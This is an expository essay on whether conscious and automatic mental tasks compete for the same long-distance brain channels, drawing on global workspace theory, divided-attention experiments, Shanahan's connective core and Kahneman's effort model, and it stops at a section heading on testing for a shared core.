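# Do conscious and non-conscious processes compete for the same communication channels? Cognitive architectures and the evidence from divided attention

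## Conscious access, automatic tasks and what they might share

People often do two things at once, one with close attention and the other with hardly any. For example, a driver may follow a familiar route while arguing on the phone. The argument takes deliberate thought, because the driver has to follow the other person's point, remember earlier ones and find a reply. The driving seems to run by itself, and the driver may remember little of it afterwards. Yet both activities need information to travel between distant parts of the same brain. Driving links vision to the hands and feet, and arguing links hearing to memory, reasoning and speech. Whether the two compete, and for what, is an open question in psychology and neuroscience.

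The question bears on theories of consciousness because several of them tie conscious thought to a channel of limited capacity. The best known is global workspace theory, in which a limited-capacity system, the global workspace, makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Conscious access means that information is available for report, reasoning and flexible control, and implies nothing about how this feels. An automatic task is one that a person does with little deliberate control, usually after long practice. The drive may fit a looser description, a semiconscious task, which a person does with slight or intermittent attention and remembers poorly. "Semiconscious task" is not an established technical category.

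Researchers have given three broad answers. The first is that automatic tasks may have their own connections. The second is that all long-distance communication in the brain may pass through one limited core. The third is that tasks may interfere with each other only where they need the same parts, or where some control process makes one of them wait. These answers are hard to compare without a clear definition of "the channel".

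### The workspace and its specialists

Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, described the nervous system as a large collection of specialised processors that work in parallel, each fast within its own domain and of little use outside it. No central executive assigns their work. The processors share a place to exchange information, which Baars compared to a blackboard in a hall full of experts. Any expert can try to post a message, but the board holds only one coherent message at a time. Experts whose messages agree can form a coalition, a temporary group of processes that influence one another and act together, and rivals can push the message off. Once posted, a message is broadcast to all the experts, and any that can understand it can use it. Baars also sketched a mechanism for the competition, in which each candidate message has a level of activation that processors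 can raise or lower. A message fades when its activation drops too low or a rival gathers more.

Baars attributed the workspace's small capacity, relative to the large system it serves, to a need for consistency. A message that met strong opposition could not stay in the workspace, so incompatible messages had to take turns. *Global Workspace Dynamics*, a later restatement of the theory, puts the operating cycle at 100 to 200 milliseconds but notes that the functional reason for the limit still lacks a satisfactory explanation. The reason matters for the driver because a need for consistency would constrain only processes that post messages, whereas a limit in the wiring would constrain any process that uses the same wires, conscious or not.

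In Baars's account, routine tasks do not need the shared workspace. He illustrates this with Hearsay, a speech-recognition program built in the 1970s. Hearsay had separate components for sound, vocabulary and grammar, which posted hypotheses to a shared workspace because none of them could identify the sounds of speech alone. Its developers then found a better method for the acoustic component, and their next program, Harpy, did the same job without the workspace. Baars thinks something similar happens when people practise a skill. At first many processors have to cooperate through the workspace, but with repetition a single specialised processor takes over.

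One of his examples is driving the same route every day. The predictable actions become less conscious over time, but the driver still partly depends on the workspace. Someone who meant to stop at the grocery store may follow the usual route home instead, because the goal was not conscious at the critical intersection.

### Ignition

Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned this psychological proposal into a hypothesis about neurons. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, started from three observations: much processing is possible without consciousness, attention is a precondition of consciousness, and some tasks require consciousness. Their examples of such tasks were holding information over time, combining operations in new ways and starting intentional behaviour.

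Baars had placed the workspace mainly in the brainstem and thalamus. In *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, Changeux and Dehaene (2008) place it in the cortex and distinguish two "computational spaces". One consists of specialised processors with short and medium-range connections. The other consists of neurons whose long axons carry signals to and from distant areas. These neurons are especially dense in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex.

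The central event in this model is ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated it in a chain of four brain areas. A very brief stimulus produced a pulse of firing that died out in the two lower areas. When the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold duration, firing also reached the two upper areas. These sent excitation back to the lower areas, which fired more strongly, and the loop sustained itself. During ignition, only the neurons that code for one object fire, across many areas, while inhibition silences neurons that code for competing objects. Changeux and Dehaene conclude that only one workspace representation can be active at a time, whereas local processors can hold several at once.

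There is good evidence for a threshold of this kind. *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* (Dehaene, 2009) reviews a masking experiment in which a digit flashed on a screen and surrounding letters followed after a variable delay. People's accuracy in judging the digit and their ratings of its visibility both jumped at a delay of around 50 milliseconds. Early brain activity grew smoothly with the delay, but from about 270 milliseconds after the digit, activity rose abruptly across frontal, parietal and temporal regions. Even at the same delay, this rise distinguished trials where people saw the digit from trials where they missed it.

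*Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reports similar late divergences for sight, hearing and touch, but their interpretation is less settled. The paper describes a dispute over whether the P3b, a late brain wave, reflects awareness or the processing that comes after it. The dispute arises because an earlier wave can remain without the P3b when people report seeing something irrelevant to their task.

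Changeux and Dehaene expect workspace activity to drop during routine tasks. In a 1998 simulation of the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, this activity rose during learning, during effortful performance and after errors. Dehaene goes further in his 2025–26 lectures, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, where he holds that virtually every automatised chain of cortical processors can operate unconsciously.

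### Where a half-attended drive falls

A stimulus can fail to ignite the workspace for more than one reason. Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, sort the possibilities by the strength of the stimulus and by whether attention is on it:

- Subliminal processing occurs when the stimulus is too weak or too brief to trigger ignition, even with attention. It can still influence a response, and its effects fade quickly.
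- Preconscious processing occurs when the stimulus is strong enough but attention is elsewhere. The activity can be intense and can reach several sensory and motor areas, but the person cannot report the stimulus at that moment.
- Conscious processing occurs when a strong stimulus has attention and ignites the workspace.

Preconscious information waits in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds. If the workspace becomes free in time, the information may enter it late, as in the delayed second response known as the psychological refractory period. If something else overwrites the buffer first, the information is lost, as in the attentional blink, where people miss the second of two closely spaced targets. Even a picture shown for 700 milliseconds at the centre of gaze can go unseen when attention is elsewhere. Victor Lamme and Ned Block dispute the label "preconscious" because they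 think such states may involve experience that the person cannot report, but their objection does not challenge the claim about access.

These categories describe how a stimulus is processed at a given moment, so a whole drive doesn't fit into any one of them. Most of what reaches the driver's eyes is strong and unattended, which makes it preconscious. Occasionally something draws attention and becomes conscious, as in Dehaene's example of a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel light is on. A semiconscious task is therefore best understood as a period of preconscious processing with short conscious episodes in it.

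Memory is a poor guide to how many conscious episodes occur during a drive, or how short they are, because a driver who was never aware of a junction and a driver who was aware of it for half a second and forgot would give the same report. Baars took the possibility of such brief episodes seriously, and suggested calling them "rapid, potentially conscious, limited-capacity-loading events" and looking for them through their momentary interference with a second task. If they are common, a drive that feels automatic could be using the workspace many times, briefly each time.

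### Content and process

Shea and Frith (2016) argue in *Dual-process theories and consciousness* that "automatic" and "non-conscious" mean different things. They treat consciousness as a property of a representation, the content that a process works on, and automaticity as a property of the process, the way one representation leads to another. Automatic processes are typically fast, can run in parallel, need no deliberate control and are relatively insensitive to cognitive load, the demand from other mental work happening at the same time. Deliberate processes are typically slow and serial, and they suffer under load. Shea and Frith allow that these may be two ends of a continuum.

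Crossing the two distinctions gives four boxes. Applied to the driver, they might look like this:

| | Automatic process | Deliberate process |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-conscious content** | Type 0: correcting a slight drift that the driver never notices | Possibly empty |
| **Conscious content** | Type 1: braking at once on seeing brake lights | Type 2: working out a reply in the argument |

Type 0 processing can be very accurate within narrow limits. In one experiment that Shea and Frith cite, people reaching for a target quickly corrected their movement when the target changed position but not when it changed colour. Shea and Frith suspect that such processing is poor at combining information from domains that the person has not previously connected. Type 1 processing starts from conscious content, so it can draw on a wider range of information, but it often relies on shortcuts that can go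 wrong.

The distinction matters because a single drive can move between these categories. A driver sees the brake lights consciously but brakes automatically, so this part of driving uses the contents of the workspace without deliberation. A finding that driving is automatic therefore does not show that it bypasses the workspace. It is also unsafe to infer that a process is automatic because it bypasses the workspace. Shea and Frith think it far from obvious that processing subliminal stimuli is always immune to load, or that it imposes no load.

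### Five things that two tasks might share

In engineering, bandwidth is how much information a channel can carry in a given time. People who say that driving and talking compete for bandwidth could mean at least five different things.

One limited resource is the broadcast slot, the single place in the workspace for a coherent message. Messages have to take turns using it. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the sight takes over the workspace and the driver loses track of the argument. The amount of information in each message matters less than one might expect. Baars points out that in short-term memory, a closely related case, "mother" and "Europe" each count as one item, although each stands for a great deal of knowledge.

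Another is long-range wiring, the nerve fibres that connect distant areas. Here "bandwidth" is closest to its literal meaning, the number of signals a set of fibres can carry per second. Dehaene's lectures describe a review of tracer studies in macaques, which found that 66 per cent of pairs of cortical areas are connected and that a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas has 92 per cent of its possible connections. Mashour and colleagues call this core a structural bottleneck. Murray Shanahan gives a similar role to what he calls the connective core, the brain's most widely connected regions and the main pathways joining them. A map of connections shows where congestion could occur, but traffic would have to be measured to find out whether the core ever reaches capacity.

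Two tasks may also need the same local representations. Baars uses the term specific interference for the way tasks that both involve speech production, or both involve vision, disrupt each other. A driver who is picturing the layout of a flat to describe it over the phone may drive worse than one who is arguing about money, because picturing the flat and watching the road both use visual areas. A wider central channel would not help, because the limit is within one specialised processor.

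Attentional amplification is a different sort of resource. Signals from higher areas strengthen some inputs at the expense of others, and they can do this without making the strengthened inputs conscious. Dehaene describes an experiment in which masked numbers that people could not see influenced their responses to later, visible numbers, but only when people could direct attention to the moment when the numbers appeared. An absorbing argument might similarly weaken the visual signals that guide steering, even with every connection between eye and hand still free, in which case competition for bandwidth would be competition for signal strength.

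Finally, there may be a scheduler, a control process that determines which task goes ahead. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice proposed one called "contention scheduling", which selects among routine activities and operates beneath a higher supervisory system. A driver who stops talking at a busy roundabout may stop because a scheduler gives driving priority, even though the driver might have capacity for both tasks. In that case, "bandwidth" is the wrong word for what interrupts the conversation.

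These candidates overlap in practice. In the neuronal version of the theory, the long-range neurons that carry the broadcast also send the amplifying signals, so a single slowdown may have several explanations. Baars reports that even very different tasks interfere while they are conscious or under voluntary control, and stop interfering once practice makes them automatic. This is evidence against local overlap as the only cause of interference, but it doesn't show whether a slot, a core or a scheduler is responsible.

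### Independence and non-competition

A task is independent of the workspace if it does not use the workspace's contents. Two tasks are non-competing if neither takes capacity that the other needs. Neither condition implies the other, though people easily infer one from the other.

Two processes can be independent and still compete for the same channels. The small steering corrections may need nothing that the workspace broadcasts, but their signals may still travel along fibres that the argument is using, much as two unrelated phone calls can share a cable. In the neuronal model, unseen stimuli can even use workspace neurons directly. Dehaene describes "failed ignition", in which these neurons become active briefly without conscious access following. He uses it to explain why unseen stimuli have tiny effects on control processes such as holding back a response. Baars likewise accepts that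 some events take up the central limited capacity although people do not report them as conscious.

Conversely, a conscious instruction can shape later non-conscious processing. In a study by Dehaene and others, people pressed one button for numbers above five and another for numbers below it, and unseen numbers biased their responses towards one button or the other. Because the pairing of numbers with buttons was arbitrary, the unseen numbers could have this effect only through an instruction that participants had consciously adopted. Such processing depends on earlier use of the workspace but need not occupy it while running. The driver's decision to go home could likewise set up a routine that leaves the workspace free for the argument.

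This makes experimental results ambiguous whether or not the tasks interfere. If talking slows a driver's braking, the cause could be any of the five shared resources, only one of which is the broadcast slot. If talking has no effect, driving may have its own connections, or the two tasks may share a channel without exceeding its capacity. An experimenter who finds no interference has to make both tasks harder until performance on one of them drops, or find separate evidence about the pathways.

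## The view that automatic tasks have channels of their own

Subtracting 9 from 37 takes conscious effort, whereas seeing a cup and picking it up does not, although vision and movement involve far more computation. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed that effort depends on whether the brain already has the connections a task needs. Picking up a cup uses specialised systems that are already connected. An unfamiliar task requires people to combine such systems in a new way, and the workspace provides the missing connections. If this is right, a routine task should not need the workspace, and a driver who knows the road could use one set of connections to steer and another to argue.

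The idea is older than workspace theory. Dehaene quotes William James, who wrote of consciousness in 1890, "In rapid, automatic, habitual action it sinks to a minimum." *Global Workspace Dynamics* offers a possible reason, comparing the broadcast to a fire alarm, which has to reach everyone because nobody knows in advance who will need to respond. Once the fire department has located the fire, it can communicate with the people concerned. Similarly, signals that return from the responding processes to the source of a broadcast may quickly establish a task-specific pathway. On a familiar road, the processes that have to respond are already identified, so a general broadcast would serve no purpose.

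### Searching for letters and digits

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from search experiments that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin ran in the 1970s. In the basic procedure, which Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) describe in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, a participant memorised one to four characters and then watched 20 displays in rapid succession, each containing one to four characters. The participant had to detect any memorised character that appeared. The load was the number of memorised characters multiplied by the number in each display, so someone who compared four memorised characters with four on the screen, one pair at a time, might need 16 comparisons per display.

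Performance depended most on the relation between targets (the characters to be found) and distractors (the other characters on the screen). Under consistent mapping, a target was never a distractor on another trial. For example, participants always looked for digits among consonants. Under varied mapping, both came from the same set, so the letter J could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. Load had a strong effect under varied mapping and almost none under consistent mapping. Every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

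The consistent searches might have been easy simply because digits and letters are familiar categories. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore trained four new people with consonants only, nine from the first half of the alphabet against nine from the second. Over 1,500 trials with 200-millisecond displays, the hit rate rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent. With 120-millisecond displays, it reached about 82 per cent after 600 more trials. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that a one-by-one search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well. Participants said they rehearsed the memorised letters laboriously for about the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped noticing any such effort.

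The experimenters then swapped the targets and the distractors. The hit rate fell below its level at the start of training, and participants needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90 per cent, which had originally taken them about 900. Some participants also reported that their target letters seemed to "jump out" of the page when they read outside the laboratory, and one would not try to read for an hour or more after a session. Participants seem to have acquired a lasting response that they could not switch off. If practice had merely sped up a flexible search, the swap should have done little harm.

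Practice alone does not produce this change. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, cite an experiment in which people practised a search task with varied mapping for 30 days. Each additional memorised item added 36.8 milliseconds to their response time in the first five days and 36.0 in the last five. In another experiment, people judged whether a word belonged to any of several memorised categories. When the answer was yes, each additional category added 92 milliseconds under varied mapping but only 2 under consistent mapping.

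Shiffrin and Schneider explained the difference by treating memory as a network of nodes, most of them inactive at any moment. An automatic process is a sequence of nodes with relatively permanent connections, so a particular input nearly always activates it without attention. The input includes the context, so the same red light can make a driver brake and a pedestrian stop walking. A controlled process is a temporary sequence that a person has to hold together with attention. People can run only one such sequence at a time without interference, unless two are slow enough to alternate.

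A search that load does not slow could still occupy the workspace, so testing the view also requires evidence from people doing two tasks at once. Schneider and Fisk asked participants to search one diagonal of a display for a particular digit among other digits (a varied search) and the other diagonal for any letter among digits (a consistent search). Participants could do both together without noticeable loss. When both diagonals required a varied search, performance on each dropped by 10 to 15 per cent, and extended training did not remove the deficit. People could also learn to hold a string of digits in memory while judging whether each of 16 words named an animal, a body part, a fruit or a piece of furniture, with a loss of less than 2 per cent on either task.

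These results are impressive, but they come from favourable conditions. In the experiment with two diagonals, the two targets never appeared together, and participants were told to give the varied search their full effort. The experiment therefore shows that people can watch for a target without impairing another search, but detecting a target can still interfere. When Shiffrin and Schneider placed previously trained targets in positions that participants were supposed to ignore, the hit rate for the current target fell to 62 per cent if both appeared in the same display, and to 77 per cent if the old target came 200 milliseconds later. Schneider and colleagues explain that such training partly teaches people an automatic attention response, which interrupts controlled processing. A driver might likewise follow an argument while watching for brake lights, but lose track of it when the lights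 come on.

Fisk and Schneider also tested people with a blood alcohol level of 0.1 per cent. Detection fell by 2.2 per cent in a consistent search and by 9.6 per cent in a varied one. The difference supports a distinction between two kinds of processing, but only indirectly bears on channels, since alcohol could disrupt controlled processing in many ways. The separation is incomplete even in the original theory, because Shiffrin and Schneider held that automatic sequences briefly enter the same short-term store that controlled processes use, and that similar items in this store make each other fade faster.

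### A network that stops needing its workspace

The 1998 simulation by Dehaene and colleagues offers a mechanism by which a task could come to run without the workspace, which the search experiments do not. Their network performs the Stroop task, naming the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour. Four units stand for words, four for ink colours and four for spoken colour names. Each word unit and each colour unit connects directly to the matching name unit. The connections from words are stronger because people read words more often than they name colours. A separate group of workspace units has random connections to and from these units.

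Workspace units act on the processors by turning their inputs up or down. If *A* is the input that a unit receives from other processors and *D* is the signal that descends to it from the workspace, then

activity = σ(*A* × *F*(*D*)),

where σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. *F*(*D*) equals 1 when there is no descending signal. It approaches 2 when the signal is strongly positive and 0 when it is strongly negative, so the workspace can almost double an input or almost silence it.

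On easy tasks, such as naming a plain colour or reading a word in a conflicting ink, the direct connections were enough and the network did not need its workspace. After trial 20, Dehaene and colleagues changed the rule without warning and rewarded the network for naming the ink instead of the word. It continued to produce the word and made a series of errors. Each error increased a variable called vigilance, *V*, which excites the workspace units:

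- After an error, *V* rises by half of its distance from 1.
- After a correct response, *V* falls by a tenth of its value.

An error when *V* is 0.2 raises it to 0.6, and it takes about ten correct responses in a row to bring it back down. For roughly 30 trials, one pattern of workspace activity followed another, and the errors destabilised the patterns that had caused them. Eventually a pattern that amplified the colour and suppressed the word became stable. At this stage, any lapse in workspace activity immediately led to an error. Meanwhile, a learning rule was strengthening the direct connections from colours to names and weakening those from words to names. The network gave correct answers for longer and longer periods without workspace activity, until this activity disappeared.

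The simulation shows that the mechanism can work. It is weaker evidence that the brain works this way, because the modellers built in the direct connections from the start and chose a rule under which success reduces vigilance. The network also performs only one task at a time, so it cannot show whether an idle workspace would be free for a second task. Brain imaging gives the model some support. Dehaene and colleagues cite studies in which activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, two regions they associate with the workspace, decreased as a task became automatic and recovered when something new happened. Lower activity could also mean that the same regions do the same job more efficiently, which training studies have to rule out.

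In the simulation, even naming a plain colour required workspace activity, and so no longer counted as routine, when the network had to delay its response until after the stimulus had gone. Similarly, a driver who has to remember a sign until the next junction may need the workspace, even if each movement of the wheel is habitual.

### Zombie modes

Francis Crick and Christof Koch arrived at a similar division through the study of vision. They suggest that the brain has a slower, all-purpose conscious mode and many "zombie modes", which produce rapid, stereotyped responses without awareness (Crick and Koch, 2003). The name recalls the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings that behave like people but experience nothing. In an interview for Caltech, Koch gave the example of reaching for a glass of water. One neural system produces the conscious sight of the glass, while a different one guides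 the arm and opens the hand.

Crick and Koch think that zombie modes are useful because predators and prey have to react fast. They add that a brain could not rely on these modes alone because it would need a vast number of them, one for each kind of situation. The conscious mode is slower but can deal with situations that have no stereotyped response.

Crick and Koch's account is the most literal version of the view, since it assigns the conscious and zombie modes partly to different anatomical routes. Visual zombie modes probably use the dorsal stream, which runs through the parietal cortex, while conscious vision depends largely on early visual areas and the ventral stream, which runs into the temporal lobe. Activity probably travels mainly forwards in a zombie mode, from the senses towards action, and in both directions in the conscious mode. The routes are not completely separate, because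 parietal activity can influence attention in the ventral stream. Crick and Koch also concede that the conscious system "may interfere somewhat with the concurrent zombie system", but they don't say where or how much.

### What the view predicts

The view's boldest prediction is that a truly automatic task does not impair a conscious task done at the same time. This is hard to test, because a defender can respond to any impairment by saying that the task was not fully automatic. Schneider and colleagues themselves doubt that any task is purely automatic or purely controlled. To avoid circularity, an experimenter has to establish automaticity independently, for instance by showing that load no longer affects the task, before adding the conscious task. Impairment would be strong evidence against the view if it remained even when the two tasks used different senses and different responses, and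 nothing in the automatic task attracted attention.

Practice should also free the workspace, so interference between two tasks should shrink and eventually vanish as one becomes routine, provided the mapping from stimuli to responses stays consistent. If the mapping varies, the interference should remain even after equally long practice.

A third prediction is that the brain processes unseen stimuli however busy attention is, because such stimuli never enter the workspace. Proponents of the view disagree about this. Dehaene accepts that automatised chains can run unconsciously but denies that non-conscious processing is independent of attention, citing masked numbers that affected people's responses only when they were attending at the right moment. These claims are consistent, since a process may need attention to amplify it without needing the workspace to broadcast it. Evidence that unseen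 stimuli lose their influence when attention is busy would therefore count against the strict version of the view but not against Dehaene's.

### Reading aloud and other long-distance routines

An obvious objection is that many routine tasks also connect distant parts of the brain. Reading aloud takes most adults little effort, yet it links visual areas at the back of the brain with speech areas in the frontal lobe. If the workspace is just the brain's long-distance wiring, such routines have to use it. The 1998 model is open to this objection because it reserves long axons for workspace neurons. Yet Dehaene and colleagues also cite evidence that words people cannot see trigger processing from perception through meaning to the primary motor cortex, so unconscious processing can evidently cross much of the brain.

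Defenders of the view can reply that the important distinction is between fixed links and links assembled on demand, whatever their length. Years of consistent practice build the link between printed letters and speech sounds, which serves the same purpose every time. But if readers were asked to tap the left foot at every word containing a K, most could start at once, though nobody has practised this. A brain with 100 specialised processors would need 9,900 one-way links to join every processor directly to every other, and it would still need a way to choose the current rule. A workspace can make a temporary link for the new instruction and leave reading to the fixed one. Long fixed links are also anatomically plausible. Crick and Koch note that cortical networks have long as well as short connections, so a forward wave of activity may skip the regions in between.

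This reply explains how reading aloud could do without the contents of the workspace, but it doesn't establish that reading aloud uses none of the workspace's capacity. According to Dehaene and colleagues, long-range connections between cortical areas come mostly from neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, which also make up the workspace in their model. A fixed link across the brain would probably start in the same layers, unless it consisted of a chain of shorter steps. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that brain imaging, once it could distinguish the layers, might show different patterns of activity in an area depending on whether it was taking part in an automatic or an effortful task. If the patterns were the same, fixed links and broadcasts might be using the same neurons, and a routine task could then slow a conscious one.

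## The view that all long-distance traffic in the brain shares one limited core

Two tasks could compete for long-distance communication even if they used mostly different neurons, as long as their routes met at the same few junctions. Shanahan (2010) describes a brain with such junctions in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*. He wanted a theory that covered octopuses and robots as well as people, so he described the global workspace by its pattern of connections. His theory supplies most of the premises for the view that conscious and automatic tasks share one limited channel, although he doesn't draw that conclusion.

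### Coalitions and the connective core

The theory starts from processes, which can be as small as a patch of visual cortex that responds to motion or as large as the set of regions behind working memory. Two processes are coupled when each continuously influences the other. Shanahan gives the example of a dog following a scent. Sniffing draws air over receptors in the dog's nose, the resulting activity guides its head and legs, and each step changes what it smells. These processes form a coalition that lasts as long as the scent holds the dog's interest. When another dog barks, the coalition breaks up and a new one forms.

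Fixed connections are enough to coordinate sniffing and walking, because the two have worked together many times before. An unfamiliar problem may require a new coalition of processes, but wiring every process directly to every other would take too much space and energy. The brain therefore needs a network that uses less of both and can still link any two processes.

A network is a set of nodes joined by links. Its mean path length is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. Its clustering coefficient is the proportion of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over all nodes. A small-world network has few links and much higher clustering than a random network of the same size, yet its mean path length is nearly as short. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed how to build one by arranging nodes in a ring, linking each to its nearest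 neighbours, and then moving one end of a few links to randomly chosen nodes. Each moved link barely changes the clustering but shortens the route between many pairs of nodes.

Some small-world networks are also modular, with densely connected groups of nodes and sparse links between the groups. Traffic between modules may then have to pass through particular nodes, called connector hubs, which Shanahan compares to major junctions in a road network. The connector hubs and the links that join them make up the connective core.

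He hypothesizes that the brain has a pronounced connective core, through which a single coalition can influence all the other processes, and that only one coalition can take over the core at a time. He allows for many minor connections outside the core but thinks that "the bulk of long-range network traffic is likely to traverse the core", and that the core can carry only a limited amount at once. He argues this from the shape of the network and gives no measurements of the traffic.

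In a later article, *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition*, Shanahan contrasts the core with a telephone network. When too many people call at once, each gets a fair share of the network's capacity, though they may have to wait or put up with a worse line. In contrast, the winning coalition prevents members of rival coalitions from communicating through the core at all. No coalition wins for long, so the core passes through a series of states while many processes work in parallel outside it.

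### The commuter on autopilot

Shanahan calls behaviour automatic to the extent that a person is not conscious of the sensations and movements that make it up. Behaviour can therefore be partly automatic. Someone who picks up a new tube of toothpaste may notice the brand but not the angle of the tube, even though the angle guides their grip. Automatic behaviour is unconscious by this definition, whereas Shea and Frith allow an automatic process to work on conscious content.

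His main illustration is a commuter crossing Victoria Station in London on a familiar route. One coalition follows the landmarks, senses the ground and steers around other people. Two others compete for the core, one composing sentences for an unfinished report and the other going over the commuter's quarrel with his wife at breakfast. The quarrel coalition wins, and its influence spreads throughout the brain. The walking coalition stays active without competing for the core. A coalition concerned with the route takes over only when the commuter finds a crowd outside the closed Underground station.

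Shanahan explains automatic behaviour by direct connections between sensory and motor processes. He assumes that coalitions can form through a web of these connections without the core, but he thinks the web is too inflexible to support new coalitions. Processes compete for the core's "narrow bandwidth" when they try to couple through it. On this point he agrees with those who give automatic tasks channels of their own. He expects unconscious sensations and movements to have little or no influence on the core, which is slightly more cautious than the illustration suggests because it allows for some influence.

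The idea that automatic and conscious traffic compete is therefore an inference from Shanahan's claims that most long-range traffic crosses the core and that the core has limited capacity. The commuter is part of a thought experiment and is not evidence either way. Walking through a crowd requires communication between visual areas at the back of the brain and motor areas in the frontal lobe. Some of these signals probably cross the core, so they may take capacity from the commuter's thoughts about the quarrel. But if practice has moved all the signals for walking onto direct connections, they belong to the minority that bypasses the core, and the commuter can walk and brood without any conflict.

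Under another reading of the same theory, interference could occur without any competition for capacity. The winning coalition influences the whole brain, including the processes that control walking. A vivid memory of the quarrel might disturb the commuter's step because its signal reached those processes, even though the walking coalition never needed the core. Shanahan does not discuss this possibility.

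### The wiring of five brains

Shanahan bases his map of the core mainly on a 2008 study by Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues, *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex*. They used diffusion imaging, a type of brain scan that tracks how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a computer can estimate where the fibres run. They divided the cortex into 998 small areas of about 1.5 square centimetres and grouped these into 66 larger regions. Only about 3 per cent of the possible pairs of small areas were connected.

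The 66 regions fell into six modules. Each hemisphere had a frontal module and a module covering parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, and the other two modules spanned the midline. Hagmann and colleagues classed strongly connected regions with a high proportion of links to other modules as connector hubs. All of these hubs lay along the midline, between the front and the back of the brain. Shanahan gives their number as 12. The researchers also treated the two midline modules as a single core and found that over 70 per cent of the connections between modules, weighted by fibre density, were attached to it.

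This is good evidence that the cortex has a central set of junctions, but weaker evidence that most long-range signals pass through them, because a connection attached to the core need only begin or end there. Visual signals that travel to the core may be used there rather than passed on. The remaining connections join the outlying modules directly. They make up a substantial share, somewhat less than 30 per cent of the total, and practised tasks might well depend on them.

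Hagmann and colleagues scanned only five people, all right-handed men aged 24 to 32. They left out structures beneath the cortex, including the thalamus, which relays signals between cortical areas. Their method cannot show which direction signals travel along a fibre, and it may miss small tracts and some connections between the hemispheres. An automatic task might use a small direct tract, so the map may exaggerate the core's share. When they tested the method on a macaque, 79 per cent of the estimated fibres matched connections known from tracer studies, 6 per cent lay where such studies had reported no connection, and the status of the rest was unknown.

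The map's main limitation is that it shows the brain's wiring but not the traffic it carries. Hagmann and colleagues also recorded brain activity in the same five men and found that regions with stronger connections tended to have more closely correlated activity. But the men were resting with their eyes closed, and a correlation does not show how close a connection is to its limit. Other kinds of recording are needed to establish that, and to establish whether the same fibres can carry several messages at once.

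Much of the core found in this study belongs to the default network, a group of regions more active at rest than during demanding tasks. If a hard argument filled the core with traffic, one might expect these regions to be more active during demanding tasks. Shanahan responds that conscious activity has at least two modes. Mind-wandering draws on the default network, while difficult or unfamiliar situations draw on a second group of regions, the cognitive control network. This is plausible, and the anterior cingulate cortex belongs both to that second network and to the connector hubs. But it also means that following an argument and driving might compete somewhere other than the densest part of the map.

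### A single pool of effort

Psychologists had proposed a general limit on mental work long before anyone could map the brain's wiring. Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, argued that most mental activities need both information specific to the activity, such as the sight of a word to be read, and a general supply that he interchangeably called effort, capacity or attention. This supply is limited, but people can divide it quite freely among activities. On this account, a driver who stops talking before turning into traffic has moved effort from the conversation to the turn.

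Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which people mentally transformed a series of digits while watching a display for a visual signal. They were much worse at detecting the signal in the pause between the digits and their answer, when they had no new digits to take in and nothing to say. Their performance on the display also closely followed the size of their pupils, which widen with mental effort. A control experiment with an artificial pupil ruled out impaired vision from the widening itself. A general limit could explain these results more easily than shared senses or shared responses could, although the experiments do not show where in the brain that limit lies.

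Kahneman compared the supply of effort to a power station that burns more fuel when someone switches on a toaster. Unlike a good power station, the mind does not fully meet the extra demand. As a task becomes harder, people put in more effort but fall further behind what it requires. Two tasks can therefore interfere even when their combined demand is well below the maximum supply.

The pool of effort is a psychological counterpart to the core, but the two would behave differently. Any activity can draw on effort, whereas the core is a route for long-distance traffic. A difficult task confined to one part of the brain would use up effort without occupying the core. People can also divide effort between tasks, while a single winner occupies Shanahan's core. Kahneman did not think that a general pool could explain all interference. He accepted that some early sensory analysis needs no effort,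 and that tasks interfere more when they use the same mechanisms, so their demands cannot simply be added together.

### A toy example

Suppose the core can carry 10 units of information per cycle. A conversation takes 8 units and driving takes 3, so the total is 11 and one unit is lost. Now suppose practice builds a direct link that carries 2 of driving's units. Driving then uses only 1 unit of the core's capacity, the total falls to 9, and nothing is lost.

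The numbers are invented, and nobody could easily replace them with real ones. Kahneman reports that attempts to measure human capacity in bits per second gave results too inconsistent to be useful. Still, the example shows how much depends on the rule for dividing the core:

| Rule for the core | No direct link | Direct link carrying 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, with the conversation first | Driving loses 1 unit | No loss |
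| Shared, with driving first | The conversation loses 1 unit | No loss |
| Winner takes all, and the conversation wins | Driving loses 3 units | Driving loses 1 unit |

The first two rows treat the core as divisible, like Kahneman's pool. The last row follows Shanahan's rule, and the loss is much greater. While the conversation occupies the core, driving can send nothing through it, so even a practised driver loses something. The loss would be brief if the two tasks took turns, for instance if driving used the core during pauses in the conversation.

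If the core is divisible, practice raises the load at which driving and conversation conflict but doesn't remove the conflict. A novice driver can hold a conversation that takes up to 7 units before anything is lost, and a practised driver one that takes up to 9. An experimenter who used an 8-unit conversation might conclude that practised driving has its own channel, but a 10-unit conversation would bring the conflict back. Only a driver whose direct links carried all 3 units would avoid it entirely.

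### How to test for a shared core

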